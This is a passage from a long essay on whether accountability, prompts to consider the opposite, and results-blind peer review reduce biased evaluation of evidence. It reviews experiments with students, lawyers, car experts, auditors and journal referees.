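The first three remove the temptation to please the audience, because there is no preferred conclusion to supply. An audience that knows little about the subject might accept any plausible story, so people would have no need to look for weak points in their reasoning. People who see no good reason for the questions may resent or ignore them.

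Tetlock made the same point to Government Executive (2017), a magazine for American public officials: "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." He added that for accountability to help, people must respect the audience and not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022) note in *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* that accountability helps only with biases that arise because people fail to use all the relevant information or to pay attention to how they are deciding. Unequal scrutiny fits this description only in part, because reviewers check studies with welcome results too little but already check those with unwelcome results closely. A general demand for reasons does not direct the extra effort to the welcome studies.

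Tetlock and colleagues point out that accountability reduced overconfidence, whereas making a task more important has increased it. Telling reviewers that their decision is important is therefore not a substitute for making them answer for it. Presumably, people try harder at whatever they were already doing when a task is important, but an audience makes them imagine someone who disagrees.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysis, list six ways in which the audiences people answer to can differ. An audience may have equal or higher status, have known or unknown views, be collaborative or adversarial, focus on process or accuracy, tolerate dissent or not, and react moderately or extremely to success and failure. Even if each of these has only two settings, there are 64 kinds of audience, and experimenters have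 tried only a few. One failed experiment therefore cannot show that accountability is useless. But the theory is also hard to refute, since almost any failure could be due to a missing condition.

### How accountability strengthened the dilution effect

When people have one useful fact and several irrelevant ones, they make less extreme predictions than they would from the useful fact alone. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. Tetlock and Boettger suspected that accountability would make it worse, because people trying to take everything into account would also use information they should ignore.

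The experiment randomly assigned 160 undergraduates to versions of two tasks. In one task, they predicted the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some were told only this. Others also read that Robert was cheerful, that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In an earlier test, at least 80 per cent of students had judged such facts useless for predicting grades. A third group read relevant facts that conflicted with his study hours, for example that he studied 31 hours a week but found most of his courses boring. A fourth read relevant facts that pointed the same way as his study hours.

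The researchers told participants that the average grade was about 3.0 and that they should predict 3.0 if the information didn't help them. Half expected a tape-recorded interview about the information they had used, and the researchers promised the other half confidentiality. The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0 in either direction.

| Participants | Hours of study only | Plus irrelevant facts | Plus contradictory facts | Plus supporting facts |
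|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not accountable | 0.575 | 0.315 | 0.175 | 0.67 |
| Accountable | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.075 | 0.78 |

Irrelevant facts moved predictions 45 per cent closer to the average when participants were not accountable, and 82 per cent closer when they were. Accountable participants' predictions were nearly as close to the average after they read about Robert's tennis as after they read that he found his courses boring, so they were treating irrelevant information almost as if it were evidence against their first judgement.

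Participants' written thoughts show how this happened. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would lower his grades, and another took the sport as a sign of energy, which would raise them. A third decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial.

The same pattern appeared in the second task, in which participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. Irrelevant facts moved the judgement 38 per cent closer to the midpoint of the scale among participants who did not have to answer for it, and 82 per cent closer among those who did.

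The other columns are evidence that the accountable participants were not simply playing safe by staying near the middle of the scale. When they had only the hours of study, their predictions were as extreme as those of the unaccountable participants, and when they had several supporting facts, their predictions were more extreme. They seem to have made fuller use of whatever information they had. They also wrote more complex thoughts than the unaccountable participants in every condition that gave more than the basic facts. Within the group that read irrelevant facts, people with more complex thoughts made predictions closer to the average. This is a problem for treating complex thinking as a measure of good judgement, because here it went with worse judgement.

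The effect could damage a review in a similar way. Suppose a referee finds that a study's authors swapped the treatment and control groups by mistake, which makes the result worthless. Because the referee must defend the report to an editor, they go through everything else too, and note a clear introduction, neat charts and a thorough list of references. If these details dilute the error's effect on the referee's judgement, the referee asks for revisions when they should reject the paper.

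Dilution could also make accountability look more effective than it is, by pulling ratings of welcome and unwelcome studies towards the middle and so narrowing the gap between them. An experimenter could test for this by adding irrelevant details to some copies of a report and checking whether accountable reviewers rate those copies differently.

### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Process accountability means answering for how one reached a judgement, and outcome accountability means answering for how it turned out. Psychologists have mostly preferred process accountability. People who will be judged on results have a reason to hope their earlier decisions were right and to defend them, while people who must explain their method have a reason to choose a sound one at the start.

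Chance is another reason to favour process accountability. If a reviewer correctly gives a study an 80 per cent probability of replicating and passes it, there is still a one in five chance that it will fail and the reviewer will look careless despite having judged well. Luck would mostly even out over a hundred reviews, but few people review that many comparable studies and then learn the results.

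Outcome accountability has a further problem when scrutiny is unequal. If a reviewer accepts a weak study with welcome results, others may build on it and discover the error. If the reviewer rejects a sound study with unwelcome results, it may never be published, and nobody learns of the mistake. The reviewer answers for only the first kind of error. To make outcomes a fair test, someone would also have to follow up a sample of the rejected studies.

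Experiments support process accountability less firmly than its reputation suggests. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter for managers, reviews experiments that emphasise its benefits and then notes gaps in them. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) lists limits on how far the earlier findings generalise. One is that researchers mostly used stable tasks in which luck played little part, such as judging other people's attitudes.

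Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) expected process accountability to improve judgements that require weighing several pieces of information and to harm those that require remembering similar cases. In two experiments, participants learned one kind of task or the other and had to justify their judgement on randomly chosen trials. Accountability did not change their accuracy or how they made their judgements in either experiment. Reviewing a study is closer to the weighing task, for which the researchers had expected a benefit.

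### Later reviews and two recent tests

Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) published a systematic review of experiments on accountability in the *Journal of Behavioral Public Administration*. They searched five databases for work published up to 2016, screened 6,559 records and kept 211 studies containing 266 experiments. The experiments cover negotiation, job interviews, staff appraisals, auditing, consumer choice and much else, but the variety of things they measure is a problem.

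Hall (2015) notes that accountability has both reduced and increased cognitive biases, and cites studies linking it to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance appraisals. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) describes two meta-analyses, or statistical summaries of many studies. In one, the effect of accountability on performance ratings varied greatly, depending for example on whether raters answered to a superior or to the person they were rating. In the other, accountability alone did not strongly motivate better performance, and its effect depended on how complex the task was.

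Axt and colleagues tested whether accountability reduces a bias that resembles unequal scrutiny. Participants in two large online samples decided which of 64 applicants to admit to an imaginary honour society, using grades, a recommendation letter, an interview score and a photograph. Half the applicants were slightly better qualified than the rest, and each half had equal numbers of attractive and unattractive faces. Participants tended to hold attractive applicants to a lower standard.

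In the accountability group, participants first read a warning that researchers would review their performance for errors. This did not reduce the bias, which was 0.28 standard deviations in the accountability group and 0.25 in the control group in the first sample, and 0.35 and 0.34 in the second. The confidence intervals rule out a reduction of more than about 40 per cent in either sample. This is good evidence that such a warning has little effect, though participants did not have to justify their decisions to anyone. Most of them also believed that they had treated attractive and unattractive applicants equally, so they may have seen nothing to correct.

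Two other remedies in the same experiment did have an effect, but one reduced careless mistakes and the other reduced bias. People who had to wait four seconds before answering became more accurate, rising from 67.5 to 69.4 per cent in the first sample and from 66.3 to 69.1 per cent in the second, but they still favoured attractive applicants as much as before. People who rehearsed a plan to ignore the applicants' faces showed less favouritism but were no more accurate.

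Lu and colleagues studied the tendency to judge wrongdoers more kindly when one benefits from the wrongdoing. In their second study, 967 participants did a typing task and learned that a "decider" would divide a penalty between them and another person. The decider either gave them the smaller penalty, although they had made more mistakes, or fairly gave them the larger one. Participants then rated the decider's moral character from 1 to 7. Those who had gained from the unfair decision gave an average rating of 4.33, compared with 4.13 among those who had lost from the fair one. Knowing that they would have to justify their ratings in writing did not significantly change this difference.

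The third study had 644 participants, who read about people who cheated in exams, took bribes or broke software copyright. Those who stood to gain from the wrongdoing rated the wrongdoer 3.10, compared with 2.73 among the others, and expecting an audio-recorded interview with an experimenter made no significant difference. In the fifth study, with 641 participants, some expected to explain how they had reached their judgement, others expected to justify its accuracy, which the researchers would compare with other people's, and a control group expected to do neither. Accountability of either kind did not reduce the bias. The fourth study also found no reduction when people had to justify themselves by standards of justice, but everyone in it was accountable, so it had no ordinary control group.

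These null results are weaker evidence than one would expect from the sample sizes, because the bias was small. In the third study it was 0.37 points, and each of the four groups had about 160 people. Given how much the ratings varied, the standard error of the difference between the accountable and unaccountable groups' biases is about 0.18 points. If accountability had halved the bias, the researchers would probably have missed it. In the second study, they could easily have missed the effect even if accountability had removed the bias completely.

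The contrast between the groups was also modest. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "I am not sure", the accountable participants in the third study rated their expectation of an interview at 5.50, against 4.61 for the control participants. Many people in the control group apparently thought they might have to explain themselves too. Lu and colleagues also suggest that people recruited online feel anonymous and may not take a promised interview seriously. They note that in an earlier experiment, on the tendency to judge people more favourably when we like them, expecting an interview eliminated the bias.

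They also offer a more worrying explanation. If moral judgements are quick reactions that people justify afterwards, asking for reasons improves the justifications without changing the judgements. Reviewers could respond in the same way.

### Which experiments measured unequal treatment

The table sorts the experiments by what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | What people judged | What researchers measured | Effect of accountability |
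|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's 1983 study | Evidence in a murder case | Order effects, memory | No primacy effect if people knew in advance |
| Tetlock and Kim | Answers to a personality test | Complexity, accuracy, confidence | All improved |
| Tetlock and colleagues | Four political issues | Complexity, opinions | More complex thoughts only with an audience of unknown views and before stating an opinion |
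| Tetlock and Boettger | A student's grades, a patient's risk | Complexity, predictions, confidence | More complex thoughts, stronger dilution |
| Ruscio | Clinical predictions | Accuracy, confidence | Better confidence judgements in some conditions, no link with accuracy |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Tasks with several clues | Accuracy, way of judging | None |
| Axt and colleagues | Applicants to an honour society | Double standard, accuracy | None |
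| Lu and colleagues | People who behaved unfairly or broke rules | Difference due to self-interest | None detected |

None of these experiments measured the rating gap, because none asked people to rate the quality of studies that supported or contradicted their beliefs. The last two measured a similar gap, a difference in treatment that the merits of the case did not justify, and accountability did not reduce it in either. But those two involved an attractive face and a smaller penalty, not a conclusion people could agree or disagree with. Accountability worked most clearly in experiments on order effects and accuracy, where people had little reason to prefer one answer.

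One figure from the 1989 experiment on political issues comes closer. Besides grading complexity, the researchers counted each person's liberal and conservative thoughts and calculated the share on the side with more. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, this share was 82 per cent with no audience, 75 per cent with an audience whose views they did not know, and 74 per cent with a conservative audience. Both audiences made people's thoughts a little less one-sided, but most thoughts still fell on one side. The group was mostly liberal, so an audience likely to disagree had about the same effect as one whose views were unknown.

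Aleksovska and colleagues also list an experiment by Hayek, Toma, Oberlé and Butera (2014) on how people treat evidence against their own preference. According to its title, "Grading reduces consideration of disconfirming evidence". Grading makes people answer for their work to whoever scores it. If reviewers respond as those participants did, grading them could make their scrutiny more unequal.

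## Tests with professionals on tasks from their own work

Most people in the accountability experiments were students or online volunteers, and most had little to gain from a particular answer. Professionals who review evidence usually know their subject, face consequences for their mistakes and work for someone who wants a certain result. A prompt to consider the opposite could help them more, because experts can think of better objections, or less, if their employer's preference makes them reluctant to find any.

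### Car experts and a suggested price

The prompt to consider the opposite has worked with experts who had no reason to prefer one answer. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested it on 60 men in the German car trade, 44 mechanics and 16 dealers, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent to each man's workplace and asked whether it was still worth repairing. He told some experts that he thought the car should sell for about 5,000 marks and others that it should sell for about 2,800, then asked whether that was too high or too low. Each expert then estimated the car's value.

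Half of the experts first had to argue against the suggested price. The experimenter told them that a friend thought the price was too high (or too low, when it was 2,800) and asked for arguments against it. The average estimates, in marks, were as follows.

| Experts | Suggested price 5,000 | Suggested price 2,800 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no arguments | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| Argued against the price | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

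The gap shrank by two thirds, or 696 marks. But each group had only 15 experts, so the standard error of the reduction is about 340 marks, and the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to the whole gap. Whether the estimates also became more accurate depends on whether the right price is what a dealer would pay for the car or what he would sell it for. An independent expert put these at 3,300 and 4,500 marks, and the experimenter did not specify which price he was asking for.

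The experts who gave arguments had also heard that the friend disagreed with the price, so the arguments may not explain the whole result. Mussweiler and colleagues considered a related possibility, that the question merely made mechanics feel free to contradict a potential customer. They reply that arguing also raised the estimates of experts who had heard the low price, and a mechanic would not offend a customer by saying his car is worth more than he thinks. Among experts who heard the high price, those who found more objections also tended to give lower estimates, but this correlation could have been due to chance.

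In a second experiment, 31 students estimated how likely two political events were after seeing a figure of 20 or 80 per cent that they believed to be random. Some first listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and the rest listed none. Arguments for the event raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever figure the student had seen, but neither detectably weakened the figure's influence. Considering the opposite therefore seems to work by offsetting the bias, so someone has to know which way the bias runs or ask for objections to every result. The researchers warn that people who wrongly believe they are biased may make an accurate judgement worse.

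### Why an assigned role resembles an employee's interest

The mechanics had no reason to want the Opel to be worth more or less, but an employee who reviews evidence about the employer's product usually wants a particular answer. Experimenters cannot assign people to jobs at random, but they can assign them to sides in a lawsuit, which puts them in a similar position. Their preference comes from the role rather than from conviction, and they stand to gain if one reading of the evidence prevails.

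Professionals normally choose whom to work for, so a lawyer who is confident of winning may have accepted the case because it was strong. If lawyers are instead assigned to sides at random and all read the same file, a systematic difference between the two sides must come from the role.

*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes a 1993 experiment in which 160 students read the file of a real motorcycle accident, in the role of either the injured rider or the driver who had hit him. Students in the rider's role predicted that a judge would award him $14,527 more than students in the driver's role predicted, a large gap for a case that an expert valued at $30,560. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour and expected a judge to find them stronger. This resembles the biased assimilation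 seen in the death-penalty study, except that the students in this experiment had acquired their opinions only minutes earlier.

Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found the same bias on a legal question. In six law classes, 391 students held short mock Supreme Court arguments about an insider-trading case. In each group, one student spoke for the government, one spoke for the defendant and one was the judge. They then predicted who would win the real case. More than half of those who had spoken for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had spoken for the defendant. In most of the classes, students had known their role for at most 40 minutes. In one, they had known it for five days, and there was no sign that the longer time made the bias worse.

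Before some students made their prediction, Spamann reminded them that they had been advocates and were now giving an opinion as neutral observers. The difference between the two sides was 26 percentage points among these students and 31 among those in the same kind of class who saw no reminder. So few students saw the reminder that it would have had to remove nearly all of the bias to produce a statistically clear effect. Still, the result fits the 1984 finding that appeals to fairness do little. Money does not seem to help either. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment in which offering 100 euros for an accurate prediction did not reduce bias among students playing prosecutors or defence lawyers.

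An assigned role may produce more or less bias than a job does. A student advocate has no salary, colleagues or promotion at risk, so employees could be more biased. However, Spamann's students argued their side aloud before they made a prediction, which may have fixed the arguments in their minds. A company reviewer, by contrast, is supposed to start out neutral.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

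In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested a remedy on the motorcycle case. They had 98 business students negotiate in 49 pairs as the rider and the driver, and asked half to write down the weaknesses in their own case beforehand. Without this prompt, riders predicted awards more than $20,000 higher than drivers did, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle within half an hour. With it, the difference was under $5,000 and only 4 per cent failed, or one pair compared with eight or nine.

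The effect is large, but besides asking for weaknesses, the prompt told the students that earlier participants had shown a self-serving bias, that riders' answers were typically $20,000 higher than drivers' and that large differences led to costly trials. A student could respond by adjusting the figure without looking at the evidence again.

Stark and Milyavsky repeated the test with 468 students at twelve American law schools, each of whom read the case as a lawyer for one side. The researchers dropped a sentence from the prompt that they thought was too suggestive, and they asked separately what the judge would award and what the student personally considered a fair settlement. The table shows how much higher the answers were from students representing the rider than from those representing the driver.

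| Question | No prompt | After listing weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| What will the judge award? | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| What would be fair? | $16,351 | $15,684 |

After listing weaknesses, the two sides no longer differed significantly in their predictions, but they disagreed about fairness as much as before. The reduction in the first row is about $11,200, with a standard error of about $6,200 based on the published figures, so it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers have firmer evidence that the prompt affected answers to the two questions differently.

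Stark and Milyavsky also excluded seven students who received the prompt but listed no weaknesses. Excluding people who ignore an instruction tends to make it look more effective, though seven among more than two hundred cannot have made much difference. Most of the others took the task seriously. One of the driver's lawyers, for example, noted that his client remembered too little to prove he had been sober.

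Rating the quality of a study resembles both predicting a judge's award and giving an opinion about a fair settlement. Stark and Milyavsky group the 1984 experiment on death-penalty evidence with the objective tasks, on which they expect the prompt to work. But the judge's decision will show whether a prediction of the award was right, while nobody will ever announce the correct quality rating for a study, which makes the rating more like an opinion about a fair settlement. If so, it might help to ask reviewers to predict an outside expert's verdict before they give their own. For judgements of fairness, Stark and Milyavsky suggest asking people to describe how the matter looks to the other side, which has reduced self-serving judgements in other research.

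Stark and Milyavsky also measured the students' need for cognitive closure, meaning how strongly a person prefers any definite answer to uncertainty. Students with a high need for closure showed more bias in favour of their side. They had expected these students to resist the prompt, but found that their response to it did not differ significantly from that of other students.

### Lawyers with real cases

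The hardest test of the prompt used practising lawyers and their own current cases. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked litigators from 44 American states to choose a case they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the chance of achieving it or something better. After the cases ended, the researchers phoned to ask what had happened, and completed these follow-up calls with 481 lawyers, 70 per cent of them in civil cases.

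Lawyers who put their chances of reaching their goal in a case at 86 to 100 per cent reached it only 70 per cent of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. More experienced lawyers' estimates were no more realistic.

The researchers randomly chose some of the lawyers to give reasons why they might fail before estimating their chances, but these lawyers were no more realistic than the others. According to Stark and Milyavsky, the researchers suggested that people who are more invested in a real case may resist such a prompt. In their introduction, the researchers had said that lawyers become invested because they have a duty to argue zealously for their clients, may need to show confidence to attract and keep them, and may come to believe what they want to happen. Most of these pressures also act on an employee who must defend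 a product to customers and later judge evidence about it.

Other explanations are possible. A litigator preparing for trial has probably already heard the weaknesses of the case from the opposing lawyer, so listing them may have added nothing new. The comparison between the groups was also imperfect, because the researchers recruited 59 per cent of the lawyers at training seminars, where they used paper questionnaires and could not control the order in which people read the questions. The researchers also could not use the cases of 378 of the 859 lawyers who gave a first interview, mostly because courts had postponed the trials.

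Even so, this result should count for more than the success with business students in predicting how the prompt would work in a job, because the participants were professionals working on their own cases, with outcomes that mattered to them. But the study measured whether their confidence was realistic, not whether they treated opposing evidence equally. A lawyer could become fairer to the other side's evidence and still be too optimistic about winning.

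### Auditors and salespeople

Accountability has had similarly uneven effects on professionals. Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000), in *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, studied how people treat new information while choosing between two options. People tend to interpret it in favour of the option they already lean towards. This form of unequal scrutiny requires no earlier conviction, since even a slight early preference makes some later information welcome and some unwelcome.

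Small distortions can add up. Suppose that ten equally strong facts, each worth one point, alternately favour option A and option B, starting with A. An impartial reader ends with a tie. A reader who shifts every fact after the first by 0.2 points towards the option in the lead gets a different result. The second fact reduces A's lead to 0.2 points instead of removing it, and A never loses the lead. After ten facts A is 1.8 points ahead, only because a fact in its favour came first. Correcting the reading of the last fact would remove only 0.2 points of that lead, so a prompt at the end of a review may come too late.

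INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) describes a test of 90 auditors from the accounting firm KPMG and 76 salespeople from a large pharmaceutical company. The researchers expected auditors to distort information less, partly because a biased audit can lead to legal liability, and salespeople to distort it more, because conviction helps them sell. Each person made three choices. The auditors decided which of two client companies should take priority, and the salespeople decided which of two doctors to visit on a short trip. Both groups then chose between two restaurants for a business dinner and between two dry cleaners.

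Auditors and salespeople both distorted the information substantially, and almost as much in choices from their own work as in other choices. Expertise and familiar material therefore did little to prevent distortion. The auditors distorted the information significantly less than the salespeople, perhaps because of their training, or perhaps because people with different habits of mind choose to become auditors.

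Some participants also had to answer for their decisions, much as they would to a supervisor. This reduced distortion somewhat among the salespeople and not at all among the auditors, who seemed to behave as if they were always accountable. If that explanation is right, adding another layer of review to a profession that already has several will achieve little, and accountability may also explain why the auditors showed less distortion. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it had no auditors who were free from their usual accountability.

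Russo and colleagues warn that people seem not to notice when they are distorting information, so they sincerely believe their choice is sound. A supervisor who knows less about the case may not notice the distortion either. Someone reviewing a colleague's report sees the reasons the colleague thought worth recording, and these will mostly favour the chosen conclusion.

A supervisor's opinion can also distort how people evaluate evidence. Auditing firms have moved towards reviewing work while it is still under way, so junior staff learn earlier what their superiors think. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, asked auditors to judge whether a company could stay in business. He traced their distortion of the evidence to learning the partner's view before they evaluated it. This suggests an easy precaution for any organisation with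 several levels of review: senior staff can withhold their opinion until the junior reviewer has written one down.

Pressure can also come from the client or the firm. In a study of highly experienced auditors, described in the Smith School of Business's *Auditors' Dilemma*, both kinds of pressure reduced scrutiny of a client's relatively aggressive accounting, which needed it most. Auditors who felt closer to the client proposed smaller corrections to its accounts, and auditors under explicit pressure proposed smaller corrections than those whose client only hinted. The researchers urge regulators not to assume that an auditing firm itself promotes good audits. The study was a quasi-experiment without full random assignment, so differences between the auditors may explain part of the result. But it comes closest to the situation of a reviewer whose employer has a preference.

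### Advertising staff who answered to different groups

A known audience can influence how people weigh evidence as well as what they conclude. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) simulated a meeting about advertisements with professionals from several agencies. Some worked in research or account service, which deals with clients, and others in the creative department. They first gave a private opinion of 12 advertisements, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Brown varied how useful the data were for predicting this and whether people expected to be accountable for their predictions.

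Accountability led research and account staff to give the data more weight than colleagues who were not accountable, but led creative staff to give them less. Brown attributes this to each group emphasising what was acceptable to the people it answered to. Supervisors in research and account service tend to favour numbers and analysis, while creative departments value empathy and personal judgement. Brown warns that accountability can therefore make it harder for a mixed group to agree.

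This complicates the advice that people should answer for how they reached a judgement rather than for the judgement itself. The advertising staff were defending their department's way of judging advertisements, not a particular advertisement, and an audience that cares only about process can still prefer one process to another. In a company, a reviewer whose manager trusts automated tests may give too little weight to a worrying interview, while one whose manager distrusts them may dismiss a sound test result.

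Accountability also had the benefit that participants paid close attention to the research and relied more on their own judgement when the research was of little use for the prediction. However, it raised their confidence whether or not their predictions were accurate, whereas in Tetlock and Kim's personality experiment it had made confidence more realistic. A simulated meeting with familiar professional loyalties may encourage people to sound sure of themselves in a way that predicting strangers' answers to a personality test does not.

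Intelligence analysts face a similar problem when they know which assessment a minister or superior wants. Two of the features Tetlock and Mellers use to classify audiences bear directly on Brown's result: whether the audience's views are known and whether it tolerates dissent. An agency could have analysts explain their reasoning to someone outside their department whose preferred conclusion and method they don't know. The agency should try this on a small scale first, since a system that helps one group of professionals may not help another, as happened with the auditors and salespeople.

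### A single session and a year of reviews

Apart from the litigators, most of these professionals and students completed a short task in a single session, so they met the prompt or the duty to justify themselves only once. A reviewer who must list weaknesses in every report may do it carefully at first and later copy the same few phrases from one form to the next, or may find it easier and become more thorough with practice. Experiments this short cannot show which happens. An organisation would have to follow the same reviewers for months to find out.

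Participants in the experiments also received a finished file or a short series of facts. In daily work, evidence may arrive over several months, and reviewers hear colleagues' opinions, see the planned release date and reach a view long before they are asked for written objections. The distortion that Russo and colleagues describe would have much more time to build up.

In a small sample, only a large estimate can reach statistical significance, so a success such as the one with the car experts may exaggerate the remedy's effect.

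## Trials in which results were hidden from those judging a study

Hiding a study's results works even if the reviewer doesn't cooperate, unlike considering the opposite or having to give reasons, because reviewers cannot hold a result against a study if they don't know it. In a reversed-result test, the two versions of the report are identical once the results are removed, so any remaining gap in ratings must be due to chance. No trial is needed to establish this, but trials can show whether reviewers guess the result anyway, whether their preferences affect some other decision instead, and what a journal loses by deciding without the results.

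Button, Bal and colleagues (2016) report in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* that referees in a 1977 experiment by Mahoney rated identical methods sections nearly twice as high when a paper's results were positive as when they were negative. Emerson and colleagues found in 2010 that reviewers for two orthopaedic journals recommended a paper more often, and caught fewer of the errors planted in it, when it reported a positive result than when it reported no difference.

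Unwelcome results in these experiments were often null results, in which the study found no effect. Button and colleagues explain that reviewers hold a small sample against a null result, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. When a small study does find an effect, reviewers tend to admire it for succeeding despite its small sample. Suppose that researchers run 1,000 small studies, only 100 of which look for an effect that exists, and that each of those 100 has a 20 per cent chance of detecting it. They will find 20 real effects. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, they will also find 45 effects that do not exist, so more than two thirds of the positive results will be wrong. The small sample is at least as serious a flaw in a positive study as in a null one, and a reviewer who sees only the methods has to decide how serious it is before knowing the result.

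The publisher of *BMC Psychology* already told reviewers of its BMC journals to judge papers only on technical and ethical standards. Button and colleagues doubt that such guidance is enough when reviewers can see the results. In the 1984 experiments, asking readers to be fair did little, which suggests that Button and colleagues are right.

### What reviewers can still guess

A journal can hide the results of a finished study from reviewers. It can also provisionally accept a plan before any data exist, as with registered reports. Results can leak to reviewers in either case.

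Researchers who have finished a study know its results when they write the introduction and methods, a problem noted in *The perceived feasibility of methods to reduce publication bias*, a survey of academics and journal editors. They may present the hypothesis that worked as the one they had all along, and a reviewer who reads "we expected the treatment to reduce anxiety" can then guess what they found. Exclusions are harder to spot, because researchers who dropped three participants to make the result significant can state a rule that excludes those three and may look sensible. Button and colleagues list similar choices, such as switching the outcome measure or collecting more data. Hiding the results from reviewers does not stop researchers from making these choices with the results in view.

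Submission itself is also a clue to a study's results. In one group of studies that Button and colleagues describe, 15 of the 26 researchers who explained why they had not written up a null finding thought it had little chance of publication. A reviewer who knows this can guess that a finished study submitted to a journal probably found something. But if a journal has a special route for papers submitted without their results, researchers may use it for old null findings. Findley, Jensen and colleagues (2016) warn in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* that reviewers might then expect weak results from every such paper.

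Reviewers may also have seen the results at a conference or in a draft online. Authors can prevent this by keeping the study private, but then they miss their colleagues' criticism. Findley and colleagues thought this was why some of the papers they received were less developed than usual.

A plan written before a study has results can still reflect earlier results. A commenter on *Pre-results review*, a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, describes laboratories that run small trial versions of a study, changing the procedure each time, until the expected effect appears, and only then plan the "real" study. Its reviewers see a precise, confidently written plan but not the versions that failed.

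Authors can also protect themselves against a null result by planning to test many hypotheses. If they test 20 independent hypotheses that are all false, the chance that at least one will pass the 5 per cent threshold is 64 per cent. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25 per cent for 20 tests.

Reviewers or editors usually see the results before publication, to check that the authors did what they had promised. At *BMC Psychology*, the same reviewers read the complete paper and could overturn the earlier decision only if the results and discussion departed from the stated aims and methods without justification. But reviewers decide what counts as justified, and one who dislikes the result could be stricter about small departures. Findley and colleagues left this step to the editors, who checked only whether the authors had carried out the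 promised tests.

### Three journals that tried it

The political science journal *Comparative Political Studies* published a special issue of papers that reviewers had judged without seeing the results. Findley and colleagues, who edited the issue, invited both study plans and finished papers with the results removed. They received 19 submissions, nine of them plans for studies that had not yet begun. One author withdrew, the editors rejected eight papers themselves, and ten went to referees, of which three were accepted after revision.

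One of the three papers had a null main result. It tested in the United Arab Emirates whether images of authoritarian leaders make people more obedient and more supportive of the regime, and found no evidence that they do. Its authors told Good Authority, a political science website, that as junior academics they were relieved the study would still be published.

One null result in three papers is weak evidence that the selection was less biased. Button and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis in which over 92 per cent of psychology and psychiatry papers claimed support for their hypotheses. If political science journals were equally biased, three papers chosen in the ordinary way would still include at least one null result about 22 per cent of the time.

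The editors learned more from the referees' reports. Referees discussed theory, the importance of the question and knowledge of the country concerned much more than usual, and they rejected papers that offered a long list of hypotheses. The journal's regular editors also judged the reports better than average. Finding referees was no harder than usual, since 37 per cent of those invited declined, compared with 47 per cent for the journal as a whole. However, nobody had the same papers reviewed in the ordinary way for comparison, and the people who praised the reports were running the experiment.

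Hiding the results did not stop referees from preferring positive ones. They repeatedly asked whether a null result would advance the debate, and decided that it would not for many of the rejected papers and one of the accepted ones. Some said that they missed the excitement of a strong finding. Marking a paper down for this may be reasonable when the theory is implausible or the experiment tests it badly, because a null result would then teach readers little. But it means that a preference for positive results can affect which studies a journal accepts even when no referee has seen a result.

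The issue attracted no qualitative research, such as case studies or ethnography. Findley and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the journal's reputation for quantitative work. Another, more fundamental reason is that researchers who develop their theory while studying a case often cannot describe the study without describing what they found. Jacobs (2019) notes that most discussion of results-blind review has covered a narrow range of methods.

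*BMC Psychology* planned a stronger test. Its publisher, BioMed Central, announced in 2016 that the first ten authors to volunteer would go through results-blind review, to show that the procedure was feasible. The journal would then randomly assign later volunteers to results-blind or ordinary review. Random assignment would have removed the main weakness of the political science issue.

*Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review*, by Button, Clark and colleagues, reports early figures. Of the first 50 research articles submitted, 14 (28 per cent) entered the study. Six had received a first decision, after an average of 46 days, compared with 82 days for the journal's ordinary papers. This suggests that results-blind review need not be slower, but six papers are very few, and their authors had volunteered.

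BMC Psychology closed the trial in 2020 and returned to its ordinary system. It describes the trial as an opt-in pilot and gives no results from a randomised comparison, so the planned test apparently never produced any. The test would have needed many more papers. If 92 per cent of papers accepted in the ordinary way report positive results, and hiding results lowers this to 80 per cent, detecting the difference reliably would take about 130 accepted papers in each group. If 28 per cent of authors volunteered, the journal would need over 900 submissions even if it accepted every volunteer's paper.

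In March 2018, the *Journal of Development Economics* and the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS) began a trial in which the journal reviewed study plans instead of finished studies. *Pre-Results Review at the Journal of Development Economics*, by Foster, Karlan and colleagues, explains that the journal committed to publishing the papers from accepted proposals whatever the results. The journal made the option permanent in late 2019, which BITSS attributes to authors' interest and the editors' good experience. A member of BITSS also told Gelman that the process had improved the studies' methods and helped editors and reviewers commit themselves before results could sway them.

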